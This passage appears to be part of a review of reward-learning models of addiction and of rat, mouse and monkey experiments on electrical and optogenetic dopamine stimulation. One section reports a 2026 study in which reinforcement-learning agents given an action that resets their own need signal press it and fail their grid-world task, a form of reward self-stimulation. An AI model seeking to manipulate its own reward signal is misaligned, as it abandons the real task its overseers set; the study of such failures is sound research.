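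The model also failed a 2010 test by Marks and colleagues, described in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021). Rats learned to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine. The experimenters then removed one lever and reduced the doses from the other. Suppose that halving the dose halves both terms in the example, so that R is 5 and D is 1. The lever's value is already far too high, but the error cannot fall below 1, so each dose still adds 0.1. The model therefore implies that the rats should value the lever more and more even though it gives them less cocaine, but they did not behave as though its value was rising.

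Jaffe and colleagues thought that cocaine might be the wrong drug for the test. Cocaine slows the removal of dopamine after neurons release it, and it makes dopamine neurons fire less. Nicotine makes them fire in bursts, which is the kind of activity that many researchers identify with the prediction error. This is a reasonable point about pharmacology, but Redish had built his model on assumptions about cocaine, so the explanation implies that the model does not fit the drug it was based on.

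Jaffe and colleagues used 134 male rats and analyzed data from 121. For ten days, rats in the blocking groups received food pellets or an infusion of nicotine together with a first cue, either a light or a tone. Control rats received the same rewards, but the first cue came at other times. For four more days, every group received the reward with a second cue, and the blocking groups received the first cue at the same time. The rats could then press one lever that only turned on a cue or another that did nothing. A score of 0.5 means that a rat pressed both levers equally.

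| Group | Score for first cue | Score for second cue |
|---|---|---|
| Food, blocking | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Food, control | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Nicotine, blocking | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Nicotine, control | 0.56 | 0.55 |

Blocking occurred with food. The second cue scored 0.59 in the blocking group and 0.69 in the control group. With nicotine, the scores were 0.57 and 0.55, and Jaffe and colleagues concluded that nicotine resists blocking. However, the nicotine control group's 0.55 was not reliably above 0.5. These rats had no earlier training to block their learning, yet they hadn't learned about the second cue, so there was no learning for blocking to prevent. The researchers acknowledge that four days may have been too short.

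They then looked at the rats in the blocking groups that had responded most to the first cue. The seven high responders to nicotine scored 0.91 for the first cue and 0.74 for the second. The eight high responders to food scored 0.92 and 0.66. Only the difference for food was statistically significant, but a test with seven rats can easily miss a real difference of 0.17, and this comparison had no control group.

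Redish reads the study more favourably. He writes that most rats showed normal blocking for nicotine and that the high responders did not, "exactly as predicted". The first statement does not match the group scores, and seven rats are only weak evidence for the second. His broader suggestion, that drugs produce runaway values in a minority of animals, is plausible because only a minority of people and rats that take drugs lose control of their use. Testing it would require a larger study that identified the vulnerable rats in advance.

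The prediction about dopamine has more support. If a drug adds its own error signal, experienced animals should release dopamine twice, once at the cue and again at the drug. Redish could already cite a 2003 experiment in which Phillips and colleagues found both surges in rats trained with cocaine. Aragona and colleagues later found the surge for the cue in the core of the nucleus accumbens and the surge for the drug in its outer part, the shell. The model uses a single error signal for both surges, so finding them in different regions supports it only partly.

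### Baselines and ordinary rewards

The results with cocaine could mean that the extra error does not exist, or that something in the brain cancels it. Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues (2009), in *A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction*, chose the second explanation. They kept Redish's floor but added a baseline that rises with long drug use, and the agent measures every reward against it. If D is 2 and the baseline has risen by 2, an expected dose produces an error of 0. The drug's value stops growing, and a new cue gains no value.

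This model produces blocking with cocaine, but Dezfouli and colleagues already knew the result of the 2007 experiment, so this was not a prediction. Their other reason for adding a baseline was that cocaine did not change choices about ordinary rewards in Redish's model. In their model, food worth 10 counts as only 8 when the baseline is 2 too high. They cite evidence that people addicted to cocaine are less sensitive to money than other people are.

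A drug may also be an ordinary large reward whose harms come later. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy took this view in 1988 in their theory of rational addiction. Each dose makes later doses more valuable, and a user who weighs the present against the future may choose to stay addicted. If so, the user's learning is working normally, and there is no reason for blocking to fail. The drug could still be harmful, but it would not give the brain a false error.

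Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) built a model of this kind in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They describe it as an extension of Redish's model, but it does not include his term D. Their agent played Snake, a game in which a snake grows as it eats and dies if it hits a wall or itself. A "drug" gave more reward than a normal seed but made the snake grow more, so it was harder to steer.

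In one version, the drug gave six times as much reward as a seed and added eight squares to the snake instead of one. The agents ended up eating slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant, and they scored worse than agents that got no reward for the drug. This version did not meet Behzadan and colleagues' mathematical condition for addiction, although they state that it did. On a board of 8 by 8 squares, their formula requires the drug to give more than 55 times as much reward as a seed. The agents may just have learned the game badly, and the researchers themselves suggest that the agents had settled into a mediocre strategy.

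### Drugs as relief of a need

Rats with free access to cocaine take several doses quickly and then space out the rest, and they take fewer doses when each one is larger. They seem to be keeping something at a steady level. A model in which the value of cocaine grows with every dose does not explain this pattern.

In *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder*, Keramati, Durand and colleagues (2017) assume that an outcome is rewarding if it brings some internal quantity, such as blood sugar, closer to its setpoint. They propose that cocaine raises a quantity of this kind. If the setpoint is 100, the current level is 60 and a dose adds 20, the gap shrinks from 40 to 20, so the dose's reward value is 20. At a level of 95, the same dose would raise the level to 115 and widen the gap from 5 to 15, so a rat would do better to wait.

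Long use also raises the setpoint, and abstinence slowly lowers it. In the experiments that Keramati and colleagues simulated, rats with one hour of access a day kept their intake low and stable. Rats with six hours took more and more, until they were taking 200 per cent more than the first group. In the model, the setpoint recovers during the 23 hours after a short session but not during the 18 hours after a long one. The turning point in the simulation was three hours a day, so the model predicts that three-hour sessions would not start an escalation but would keep intake high in rats that had already escalated.

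It is hard to say in what sense this is a false signal of a bodily need. Keramati and colleagues suggest that the internal quantity is the background level of dopamine in the striatum, the larger region that includes the accumbens. Cocaine does raise that level, so the signal is false only if the level normally indicates something else, such as the body being well supplied, and the model does not specify what that would be. After months of use the setpoint has moved, and the next dose closes a real gap between the level and the setpoint, even though earlier doses created that gap.

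Redish now accepts that models of this type may describe most animals in drug experiments. He suggests that these animals are trying to stay at a satisfying level, and that addiction is something different that affects the others.

### Drugs and levels of choice

Many people take a drug while saying it is not worth taking. The models so far don't explain this well, because each gives the agent a single value for the drug. *Discounting and Drug Seeking in Biological Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Palod, Baths and colleagues, 2025) instead divides choice into levels. For example, someone who wants coffee picks a café at the top level, walks to the door at a lower level and moves each leg at the bottom level. Each level learns its values from the level above. This arrangement is based on a chain of dopamine connections that runs from the lower part of the striatum, where the accumbens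 is, to upper parts that control habits.

Their agent chose between food worth 15 and a drug worth 15 that was followed by a punishment of 10. The drug also added 3 to the prediction error at each level. If we ignore discounting and assume the top level values the drug at 5, the middle level settles at 8 and the bottom level at 11, because each adds 3 to the value it learns from the level above. The agent would then choose an alternative worth 7 over the drug if the top level were in control, but would choose the drug if either lower level were. Food adds nothing extra to the prediction error, so all three levels learn the same value for it.

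Each error in this model eventually reaches zero because the model, unlike Redish's formula, sets no minimum for it. The drug's value stays finite and is wrong by a different amount at each level.

Earlier versions of the model left out discounting, which is hard to add because one step at the top level contains several at the bottom. If every level used the same discount factor per step, the levels would assign different values even to food. Palod and colleagues solved this by using a factor of 0.9 at the top and its fourth root, about 0.974, at the bottom, because four bottom steps make up one top step. In their simulations, agents that discounted more steeply sought the drug more at every level, because the punishment comes after the drug and steeper discounting gives it less weight.

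The disagreement between levels comes from a bias that the researchers added to every level themselves, so it is not a discovery about the brain. Keramati and colleagues also dispute the evidence that habit drives drug use. They argue that the claim has no direct, unequivocal experimental support, and that rats seek cocaine because they plan to satisfy a need that has grown. Boris Gutkin co-authored both models. Redish adds the example of an addict who robs a shop to pay for drugs, which is unlikely to be a well-practised habit.

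### Agents that can refill their own satiation signal

In all these models the programmer decides what the drug does to the agent. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave agents an action that affected their own reward signal and tested whether they learned to use it sensibly. The agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. They also had three needs that grew over time. Seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors relieved these needs, and relief was rewarded. The extra action reset all three needs to zero without accomplishing anything in the world.

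Relief can give the agent a total reward of at most 0.75 in an episode, however often it presses. Each of its three needs starts at 0.5, and the reward is the fall in the sum of their squares, which starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. When the needs grow back, the agent loses exactly as much reward as the next reset returns. On all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, at least one route to the goal gave a total reward above 0.75, and the best routes he found with the reset available used it only once or twice.

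With the reset action available, the agents still learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second grid world, they learned it in none of 20 runs with the reset and in all 20 without it. Adding a penalty for each press of the reset helped when the penalty was large enough. Only 3 of 20 runs succeeded with a penalty of 0.01, but every run succeeded with a penalty of 0.1. In a smaller grid, a perfect agent would have stopped pressing once the penalty passed 0.0114 when needs grew slowly, or 0.035 when they grew faster.

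Metoyer's result shows that a self-induced signal can ruin learning even when it is limited and worth no more than the real goal. In Redish's model, by contrast, the drug does harm because its value has no upper limit. Metoyer's agents did not behave like rats pressing a lever for current, since their choices stayed close to random throughout training, and he makes no claim about evolved or learned rewards in animals.

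### From simulated agents to animals

A simulation can show that a set of assumptions is enough to produce some behaviour. Redish's agent, for example, moved from casual to heavy drug use although its sensitivity to dopamine never changed. Addiction therefore does not logically require a change in sensitivity, but the simulation is not evidence that sensitivity stays the same in real brains, and many experiments suggest that it does not.

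Different assumptions can also produce the same behaviour. An agent may work hard for a drug because the drug's value has grown without limit, because its setpoint has risen, or because a low level of its hierarchy controls its behaviour. Fitting data on how hard rats will work for a drug does not show which explanation is right. The blocking and reduced-dose experiments are more useful because the models predict different results for them, and the results for cocaine are evidence against the extra error in its original form.

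Redish now treats addiction as a symptom with many possible causes, including excess dopamine, habit, impatience and false beliefs, such as a teenager's idea that smoking will make him attractive. This account is more believable than one with a single cause, but harder to refute. If a rat shows blocking with nicotine, a defender can always say that the rat was not one of the vulnerable ones.

The models also don't show whether a drug's signal is false. R is a number the programmer picks, and no variable in Redish's formula represents whether the dose did the animal any good. D is itself a guess about one of the drug's many effects. Experimenters can produce something much closer to D alone by using light to activate dopamine neurons on the trials they choose, with no drug in the blood.

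## Animal experiments with electrodes and light

Experimenters induced reward signals with electrodes long before they could do so with light. Current from an electrode excites every kind of neuron near its tip, so the older experiments show how animals respond to an induced signal but not which cells carry it. Most popular ideas about artificial pleasure also come from these experiments, including the idea of a rat that starves while pressing a lever for stimulation.

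### Olds and Milner's electrodes

The discovery was accidental. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), Olds was using a hand-held button to give a rat short bursts of current in an open field when he noticed that it kept returning to the spot where it had last received one. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, then described experiments in which rats could switch on the current themselves.

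Olds and Milner put electrodes at different sites in the brains of 15 rats. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes the procedure. For three hours a day, pressing a lever sent current through the electrode, and for the next 30 minutes pressing the lever had no effect. Olds and Milner counted the half-minute periods in which the rat pressed the lever at least once.

SimpleStudy's revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, list the scores for each site. Four rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the forebrain, responded in 75 to 92 per cent of the half-minutes when the lever delivered current and in 6 to 21 per cent when it did not. A rat with its electrode in the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain, responded in 6 per cent with the current on and 3 per cent with it off.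 Two rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate, a relay for hearing, never responded while the current was on but did so in 21 to 31 per cent of the half-minutes when it was off, as if they disliked the stimulation.

The septal rats pressed less when the current stopped, which shows that they were not pressing for the sake of pressing. The differences between sites show that the effect depends on where in the brain the current is delivered. Most of the other sites had only one or two rats, so the experiment provides little evidence about them. Olds and Milner described the control that septal stimulation had over the rats as "possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward previously used in animal experimentation".

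Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported hourly rates and a better baseline. In his box, a rat pressed the pedal about 25 times in the first hour even without current, because it had to stand there to look out of the only opening. After that it pressed about five times an hour or less. With a rewarding current it pressed at least 200 times an hour. Rates were often around 5,000 an hour when the electrode was in the back of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that regulates hunger and other bodily needs, and reached 7,000 at one site in the midbrain.

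Olds made hungry rats run through a maze to reach the pedal, to test whether they sought the current or whether each pulse just set off another press. Their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on the first day, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three days. They had received no current yet on those three days, so they must have remembered it from the day before. In another test, well-fed rats crossed an electrified grid to reach a pedal, and they tolerated far more painful shocks than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would tolerate to eat.

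Rats therefore respond to the induced signal as they do to food. They learn a route when rewarded with it, remember the route overnight, and will make sacrifices to get more. These tests all measure learning or wanting, not liking.

Olds also found that an animal's bodily state could change how rewarding the current was. At some sites, rats pressed more when they were hungry. A castrated rat with an electrode at another site pressed for a weak current when its testosterone was high, but when its testosterone was low, it would not press even for a current more than three times as strong. Across 16 rats, hunger tended to increase pressing at sites where testosterone reduced it, and vice versa. Olds inferred that he was stimulating separate systems for food and sex.

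Recordings from single neurons support the idea that current acts on circuits for natural rewards. Rolls, Burton and Mora (1980), in *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward*, found neurons in the monkey hypothalamus that responded both to rewarding stimulation and to food when the monkey was hungry. At such sites, an electrode bypasses the tongue and the gut but activates part of a system that evolved to deal with food.

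### Whether rats starve for stimulation

In Olds's long tests, how long rats kept pressing a lever for brain stimulation depended on where the electrode was. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes in the forebrain slowed down much sooner. One with a septal electrode pressed 1,000 times whether it had the lever for one hour a day or all 24. These tests do not show what happens in the best-known version of the story, in which a rat presses the lever until it dies.

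Earlier evidence suggested that rats might prefer stimulation to food. HedWeb's *James Olds* reproduces part of a 1956 article in which Olds described a hungry rat that received current on its way to food, stopped there, and never reached the food. This was a single short test, so it doesn't show that a rat would starve itself for stimulation.

The claim that rats will starve themselves for brain stimulation rests largely on an experiment by Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*. Their rats could press for food or for stimulation, and some chose stimulation to the point of starvation. However, both were available only during a limited daily session, which later accounts usually give as one hour, so the rats could not make up for a missed meal afterwards.

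The experiment shows that some rats prefer stimulation to food when they don't have time for both, even as they lose weight, but it does not show that a rat with food always in reach would starve. Suppose a rat needs 40 minutes to earn a day's food. If the session lasts an hour, it will earn too little food whenever it spends more than 20 minutes on stimulation. If both levers worked all day, it could press for stimulation for 20 hours and still have time to eat.

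Growing hunger makes food more attractive to the rat, but Olds found that it can also make the current more attractive, depending on where the electrode is. A starving rat may therefore want both more than before and keep choosing the current.

This is clearly harmful, though the timetable contributes to the harm. Sugar would not have this effect on the same timetable, because a rat that chose it would take in calories.

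### Competition and addition with sucrose

To choose between electrical stimulation and food, a rat's brain must somehow compare them. Peter Shizgal, a neuroscientist at Concordia University in Montreal, and his colleague Kent Conover studied this comparison in experiments published in 1994. They offered rats a choice between a sucrose solution and short bursts of stimulation in the hypothalamus, and varied the strength of the stimulation. The rats preferred sucrose when the stimulation was weak, but switched to the stimulation when it was strong.

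This switch shows only that rats can rank the two rewards. Conover and Shizgal also tested whether the values add. Suppose a drop of sucrose is worth 10, a burst of current 8, and a stronger burst 15. If the brain adds the values on one scale, the sucrose and the weaker burst together are worth 18, and a rat should prefer them to the stronger burst. If the brain registers only the larger value, the combination is worth 10, and the rat should choose the stronger burst. The rats behaved as though the values added, and they valued sucrose with stimulation more than the same stimulation alone.

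When choosing between induced and natural rewards, a rat seems to value both on the same scale. But Conover and Shizgal found that sucrose lost value as it collected in the gut, while stimulation kept its value. Feedback from the body reduced the reward of sugar but not that of the current. The shared scale would explain why a rat can compare the two sensibly on any one trial, and the lack of feedback on stimulation would explain why it still takes far too much over a day.

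Later work from Shizgal's laboratory, *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage in the final common path*, argues against identifying this common scale with dopamine in the case of electrical stimulation. If a current can be rewarding without its effect having to pass through dopamine neurons, we cannot treat experiments with electrodes as experiments on dopamine.

### More eating without more liking

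Electrically stimulating the side of the hypothalamus can make a well-fed rat start eating. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that every rat that ate when stimulated would also work hard to stimulate itself. This was puzzling at the time because many psychologists thought that reward meant reducing a drive such as hunger, but the same current seemed to increase hunger and reward the rat.

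One explanation is that rats eat more because the current makes food taste better. They might also press the lever because the current itself feels like something delicious. In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested whether the current improved the taste of food by giving rats the standard test of facial reactions to taste with the current on and off.

Stimulation made the rats eat about four times as much, but it did not make them lick their lips more when they tasted sugar. If anything, they showed slightly more signs of dislike. It had increased wanting without increasing liking. Destroying dopamine in the accumbens removes wanting but leaves liking in place, so both experiments support a distinction between the two.

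But the face test measures how much a rat likes a taste, so it cannot measure any pleasure from the current that doesn't involve taste. Berridge and Valenstein therefore ruled out one reason for thinking that the current is pleasant, but a self-stimulating rat may still feel some other kind of pleasure. Their result makes it unsafe to call these electrode sites "pleasure centres" just because rats will work for current there.

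### Reinforcement from a pulse of light

An electrode excites all the cells around it, but optogenetics lets experimenters stimulate only one type of neuron. They inject a virus carrying the gene for channelrhodopsin, a protein that makes a neuron fire when blue light reaches it. They use animals bred so that the gene works only in dopamine neurons, and lower an optical fibre into the ventral tegmental area, the part of the midbrain that supplies dopamine to the accumbens. Laser light makes those neurons fire within milliseconds, while neighbouring cells do not respond because they lack the protein.

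A natural reward makes dopamine neurons fire faster for only about a fifth of a second, but nearly all the earlier evidence that dopamine reinforces behaviour came from drugs and other methods that raise it for minutes. In *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward*, Kim, Baratta and colleagues (2012) tested whether a burst of natural length was enough to reinforce behaviour. A mouse could poke its nose into either of two holes, only one of which triggered a single 200-millisecond flash of light.

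In four mice, about 91 per cent of the dopamine neurons near the injection carried the protein. All four came to prefer the hole that delivered the flash. In four others the injection had largely failed, and only 17 per cent of the neurons carried the protein. Neither these mice nor seven that had received no virus showed a preference. When Kim and colleagues switched off the laser, the mice that had learned the preference kept it for a few days, then gradually lost it.

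Those few days show that the mice had learned something about the hole. Dopamine also makes mice move about more, and a mouse that was merely restless might poke its nose into things more often, but the restlessness should stop when the laser does.

Kim and colleagues also raised the number of pokes required for each flash. The mice gave up when a flash required between 4 and 20 pokes, close to the 5 to 25 responses reported in earlier experiments with electrodes in the hypothalamus. However, the mice poked much more slowly than rats with electrodes press levers, and the laser reached only one side of the brain.

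A burst of dopamine can thus reinforce an action without any previous link to food. Adamantidis and colleagues had found that mice preferred food with laser stimulation to food alone but would not work for the laser alone, although each stimulation lasted four times as long as Kim's flash. Kim and colleagues point out that those mice were tested with the laser alone only after their food had stopped coming, so disappointment may have outweighed a modest reward from the laser.

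### Undoing blocking

Rats usually ignore a new cue if an older one already predicts the reward. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues used this in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (2013) to test whether artificially triggered dopamine could take the place of a prediction error. The rats first learned that a sound predicted sucrose. The experimenters then added a visual cue to the sound and gave the same sucrose. As each rat drank, a laser made its dopamine neurons fire 20 times a second (20 Hz) for one second.

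If the rat fully expects sucrose worth 10, the natural error is 0. If the laser adds an error of 3 and the learning rate is 0.1, the visual cue's value rises by 0.3 on the first trial. The rat should then go to the sucrose port when the visual cue appears alone.

On the first test trial, rats that had received the laser with their sucrose responded more to the visual cue than did either littermates without the protein or rats that had received the same stimulation between trials. The second control group rules out a general effect of stimulation. The advantage shrank over the three test trials, and the average difference across them narrowly missed statistical significance.

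The laser might instead have made the sucrose more rewarding, which would have produced a natural prediction error. To test this, Steinberg and colleagues stimulated rats while they drank one of two equally attractive flavours of sucrose. The rats did not come to prefer the flavour paired with the laser.

In another experiment, they replaced the sucrose with water. Rats normally lose interest quickly, but those that received the laser with the water kept going to the port. The next day, without the laser, these rats still got to the port sooner than the others, though they spent no more time there. The induced signal had replaced the disappointment that would have corrected their expectation. This is direct evidence for the danger that Carruthers's account of learning raises, since the rats kept a false expectation despite the evidence against it.

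The visual cue would also have gained value if the laser was a small extra reward rather than a prediction error, because an unexpected reward produces a prediction error. Experimenters can distinguish these two possibilities by giving the laser with the sucrose from the beginning. If the sucrose is worth 10 and the laser is a reward worth 3, the rat will come to expect 13. It will still get 13 when the visual cue is added, which blocks learning about the cue. If the laser is an error of 3, it will add 3 however much the rat expects, and the cue will gain value. The laser would then behave like the extra term D in Redish's model of cocaine.

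### Teaching at 20 Hz and reward at 50 Hz

In *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons depend on stimulation frequency* (2024), Millard, Hoang and colleagues addressed the same ambiguity by varying how fast they made dopamine neurons fire. These neurons naturally signal prediction errors with bursts of 10 to 20 Hz lasting about 300 to 600 milliseconds. Self-stimulation experiments in rats commonly use 50 Hz or more. Millard and colleagues stimulated six rats at 20 Hz and five at 50 Hz, in one-second bursts.

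Each rat first heard two sounds, one paired with sucrose pellets and the other with laser stimulation. The rats moved about more during both sounds as training went on, but they visited the food port only for the one paired with pellets. They then learned to press one lever for pellets and another for the laser. At first every press produced a reward. Later a reward took an average of five presses, and finally ten.

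The 20 Hz rats pressed for the laser when every press delivered it, but mostly stopped when it took more work, although they kept working for pellets. The 50 Hz rats worked about as hard for the laser as for food. The 20 Hz rats also poked their noses into a hole at a very high rate when each poke delivered the laser. The rate at which an animal responds when every response is rewarded is therefore a poor measure of how much it values the reward.

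The rats then took a transfer test, in which the sounds played while both levers were available but neither produced a reward. If a sound makes the rat think of a particular reward, the rat should press the lever that used to produce that reward. If the sound has only acquired a general value, the rat should press both levers more. If the sound does not motivate the rat, pressing should not change. The food sound made both groups press the food lever. The laser sound made the 50 Hz rats press the laser lever, but it did not make the 20 Hz rats press either lever more. Millard and colleagues repeated this comparison with new rats, each trained with only food or only the 20 Hz laser, and got the same result.

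A laser that had no effect would also fail this test, so Millard and colleagues used the 20 Hz laser to undo blocking in nine other rats to show that it worked. Two visual cues predicted two different foods. They added a new sound to each cue and switched on the laser when one of the foods arrived. Later, the rats spent more time at the food port during the sound that had been paired with the laser than during the other sound. The difference was small, but it agrees with Steinberg's result.

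The rats then ate the food that had been paired with that sound. Half of them were injected with lithium chloride straight afterwards, which made them feel ill. The others were injected six hours later, too late for them to link the illness to the food. When the sound played again, the rats that had learned to dislike the food spent less time at the port. The sound must have made the rats expect that particular food, because their dislike of it should have made no difference if the laser had only attached value to the sound.

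| Test | 20 Hz laser | 50 Hz laser |
|---|---|---|
| Rats respond when each response pays | Yes | Yes |
| Rats keep working when rewards take more presses | No | Yes |
| Its sound makes rats press the matching lever | No | Yes |
| Its sound makes rats press both levers more | No | No |
| It undoes blocking | Yes | Not tested |

The two frequencies did not seem to act on different neurons. The nine rats also pressed for 50 Hz stimulation, and those that had learned most from the 20 Hz laser tended to press most (a correlation of about 0.6). Recordings from seven neurons showed that both frequencies produced a similar number of spikes in one second, because the neurons could not fire on every pulse at 50 Hz. At 50 Hz, more of the spikes came at the beginning. In three rats, 50 Hz also released more dopamine in the accumbens than 20 Hz did. A food pellet raised dopamine for longer than either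 frequency, and the rise was larger than with 20 Hz but not detectably different in size from the rise with 50 Hz.

Millard and colleagues conclude that the natural error signal drives learning without itself being a reward, and that 50 Hz stimulation creates an unnatural event which rats treat as a reward in its own right. If so, whether induced signals are like natural ones depends on the frequency. Laser stimulation at 20 Hz resembles the signal that lets rats learn from food, whereas at 50 Hz it resembles the food itself.

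The evidence that 20 Hz stimulation has no value is weaker than the evidence that it can drive learning. Neither sound paired with laser stimulation made rats press both levers more, which the researchers take as evidence against general value. But the sound paired with food did not do so either, and food is valuable to a hungry rat. The 20 Hz stimulation may also just be a small reward. It released less dopamine, rats accepted it when it took little effort to get, and with only six rats, a weak effect in the transfer test would be easy to miss. Testing several frequencies while holding total dopamine release constant would help show whether there are two kinds of signal or one that varies in strength.

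Millard and colleagues also suggest that people who take drugs may be seeking a specific experience, much as the 50 Hz rats seek one. This is speculation, since the rats took no drugs.

### Replacing water with light

If a burst of dopamine can do everything a natural reward does for learning, it should be possible to train an animal without any natural reward. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, trained mice this way. One odour was followed by laser stimulation on 75 per cent of trials, and another was followed by nothing. The laser stimulated dopamine fibres in the outer part of the accumbens, on one side only. The researchers adjusted it for each mouse so that it released about as much dopamine as a drop of water did in a thirsty mouse.

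Over days of training, dopamine began to rise at the odour that predicted the laser. It dipped when an expected stimulation did not come, and the laser released slightly less dopamine when the mouse could predict it. Water produces the same pattern. The mice also moved their faces more after the odour that predicted stimulation, as though they expected something. An induced signal can therefore become predictable, at least in part, and the learned route can start from it. This counts against treating every induced burst as a prediction error that expectation cannot reduce.

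The learned rise at the odour, however, was only about 5 per cent of the response to an unexpected drop of water. Some reduction is normal, because the laser came 1.5 seconds after the odour began and on only three trials in four. Campbell and colleagues estimate that the discount factor in these neurons is about 0.53 per second, so a fully trained odour should produce 0.53 to the power 1.5, times 0.75, or about 29 per cent of the response to the reward itself. On this rough calculation, the measured response was about a sixth of what the theory predicts. Campbell and colleagues suggest that they stimulated too few fibres, or that the laser lacked something that normally comes with a natural reward. The first explanation would mean that the artificial and natural signals are alike, while the second would mean that dopamine alone does not fully reproduce a reward.

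The researchers also worked out how the brain might calculate the error. Training with the laser made neurons in the accumbens that carry a receptor called D1 respond more strongly to the odour. These neurons seem to hold the prediction. The researchers then used light to switch on the D1 neurons in untrained mice and recorded the activity of the dopamine neurons.

Suppose that the D1 neurons signal a value of 10, no reward comes, and γ is 0.9. By the temporal-difference formula, the error is 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 when the neurons switch on, 9 − 10 = −1 while they stay on, and 0 − 10 = −10 when they switch off. The dopamine neurons followed this pattern, with a burst at the start, activity slightly below normal during a long stimulation, and a dip at the end. No training was necessary, so the subtraction appears to be built into the circuit.

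An induced signal that enters this circuit is processed by the same mechanism as a natural reward, as a test with water showed. When a drug silenced the outer accumbens, dopamine neurons responded much more to water that the mouse expected, but not to unexpected water. Without the prediction, the neurons responded to expected water as if it were unexpected.

Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, collected reactions from other researchers. Nathaniel Daw of Princeton called it "a really beautiful study" and thought it strengthened the prediction-error account. Kauê Costa of the University of Alabama at Birmingham pointed out that the mice had only moved their faces, and said a change in their choices would be more convincing. Vijay Namboodiri of the University of California, San Francisco, said the results do not completely rule out his own theory, in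 which dopamine neurons signal whether an important event has a causal link to a recent one.

In a different experiment, Pan Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues trained mice that continually changed their choices to obtain laser stimulation of dopamine neurons, and a standard learning model described the choices well. But the researchers also played a sound with the stimulation. *Sensory Cues Potentiate VTA Dopamine Mediated Reinforcement* reports that rats whose laser came with a sensory cue made many more extra nose pokes than rats that got the laser alone. An experimenter who adds a sound may therefore be measuring a learned reward along with the induced one.

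### Whether dopamine carries value or only teaches

Experiments on monkeys are the best evidence that artificial dopamine stimulation adds value. In *Dopamine Neuron-Specific Optogenetic Stimulation in Rhesus Macaques*, monkeys chose between two cues that predicted the same juice, one of which also predicted laser stimulation. Their dopamine neurons came to respond more strongly to the cue that predicted the laser. The monkeys began to prefer that cue over the course of 20 to 25 repetitions, according to *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, a review that defends the prediction-error account.

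If dopamine only drives learning, the laser may have simply helped the monkeys learn faster that the cue meant juice. Their preference should then disappear once they had learned as much about the other cue. If it lasted, the laser must have added value of its own. Steinberg's rats, unlike the monkeys, did not come to prefer the flavour they drank under the laser, so the effect may depend on the species or the type of test.

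Dudman reports in *Dissociable contributions of phasic dopamine activity to reward and prediction* that stimulation at the time of reward can start and maintain reward-seeking, even when it matches natural levels. This is hard to reconcile with the strictest reading of Millard's results, that a natural burst of dopamine is not rewarding at all. It fits better with the idea that such a burst is a weak reward that animals will not work very hard for.

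In one experiment, stimulation reinforced an action but did not reproduce the effect of a natural reward on choices. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* reports that five pulses of light at 25 Hz were enough to make mice poke their noses into a hole. In a task where the better option changed from time to time, the same stimulation did not change their choices as a natural reward did. A natural reward in such a task is also evidence about which option is currently good. A mouse that has worked this out can use that evidence, which a burst of dopamine without the reward does not provide.

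Critics of the prediction-error account propose other roles for dopamine. Coddington (2023) argues that it sets the learning rate, so that more dopamine makes an animal learn more from the same experience. In the simple formula, this could not undo blocking, because doubling the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.2 still adds nothing when the error is 0. This objection may not apply to Coddington's model, in which learning changes the animal's behavior directly rather than through a learned value, but the model still needs some other error for the laser to amplify.

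A more radical proposal is that dopamine neurons control how forcefully an animal acts and have no effect on learning. Dopamine may well affect force, but that alone does not easily explain why Kim's mice kept choosing the right hole for days after the laser stopped, or why Steinberg's rats responded to the visual cue in a test without any stimulation.

Self-stimulation also creates a problem for the prediction-error account. If every induced burst is an error that the rat cannot learn to expect, the value of the lever should rise forever, as it does in Redish's model. But Olds reported that his rats pressed at the same rate for months. One rat with an electrode in the forebrain pressed about 750 times an hour for 15 days. Rats can press much faster than this, so physical exhaustion does not explain why it did not speed up. Shizgal has also argued, in *Heretical thoughts about the role of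 phasic dopamine signaling in learning*, that data from electrical and optical self-stimulation do not fit easily with the idea that dopamine errors cause learning. Campbell and colleagues found a small drop in the response to a predicted laser, which suggests that the brain can learn to expect an induced burst. This offers a partial answer, but it is unknown whether the drop is large enough to stop the lever's value from rising forever.

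The dispute affects how an induced signal could be false. If dopamine carries value, a laser burst falsely signals to the brain that something good has happened. If dopamine only drives learning, the burst makes the brain learn as though its predictions had been wrong, and the error comes later, when a cue makes the rat expect food that is not there. Steinberg's rats, which hurried to a port that now held only water, are an example of this later error under either account.

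Dopamine neurons' responses to natural cues also depend on the animal's needs. The neurons fire in bursts of about 20 Hz at cues for food and water, and *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* (2025) shows that hunger controls how they respond to such cues. Laser light makes them fire whether or not the animal has eaten. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, mice worked for 50 Hz stimulation of dopamine neurons in a neighbouring part of the midbrain and showed no sign of having had enough. A rat that has eaten its fill stops working for sugar because the sugar has changed its body. Stimulation leaves the body as hungry or as full as before, so the rat's brain gets no signal that the need has been met.

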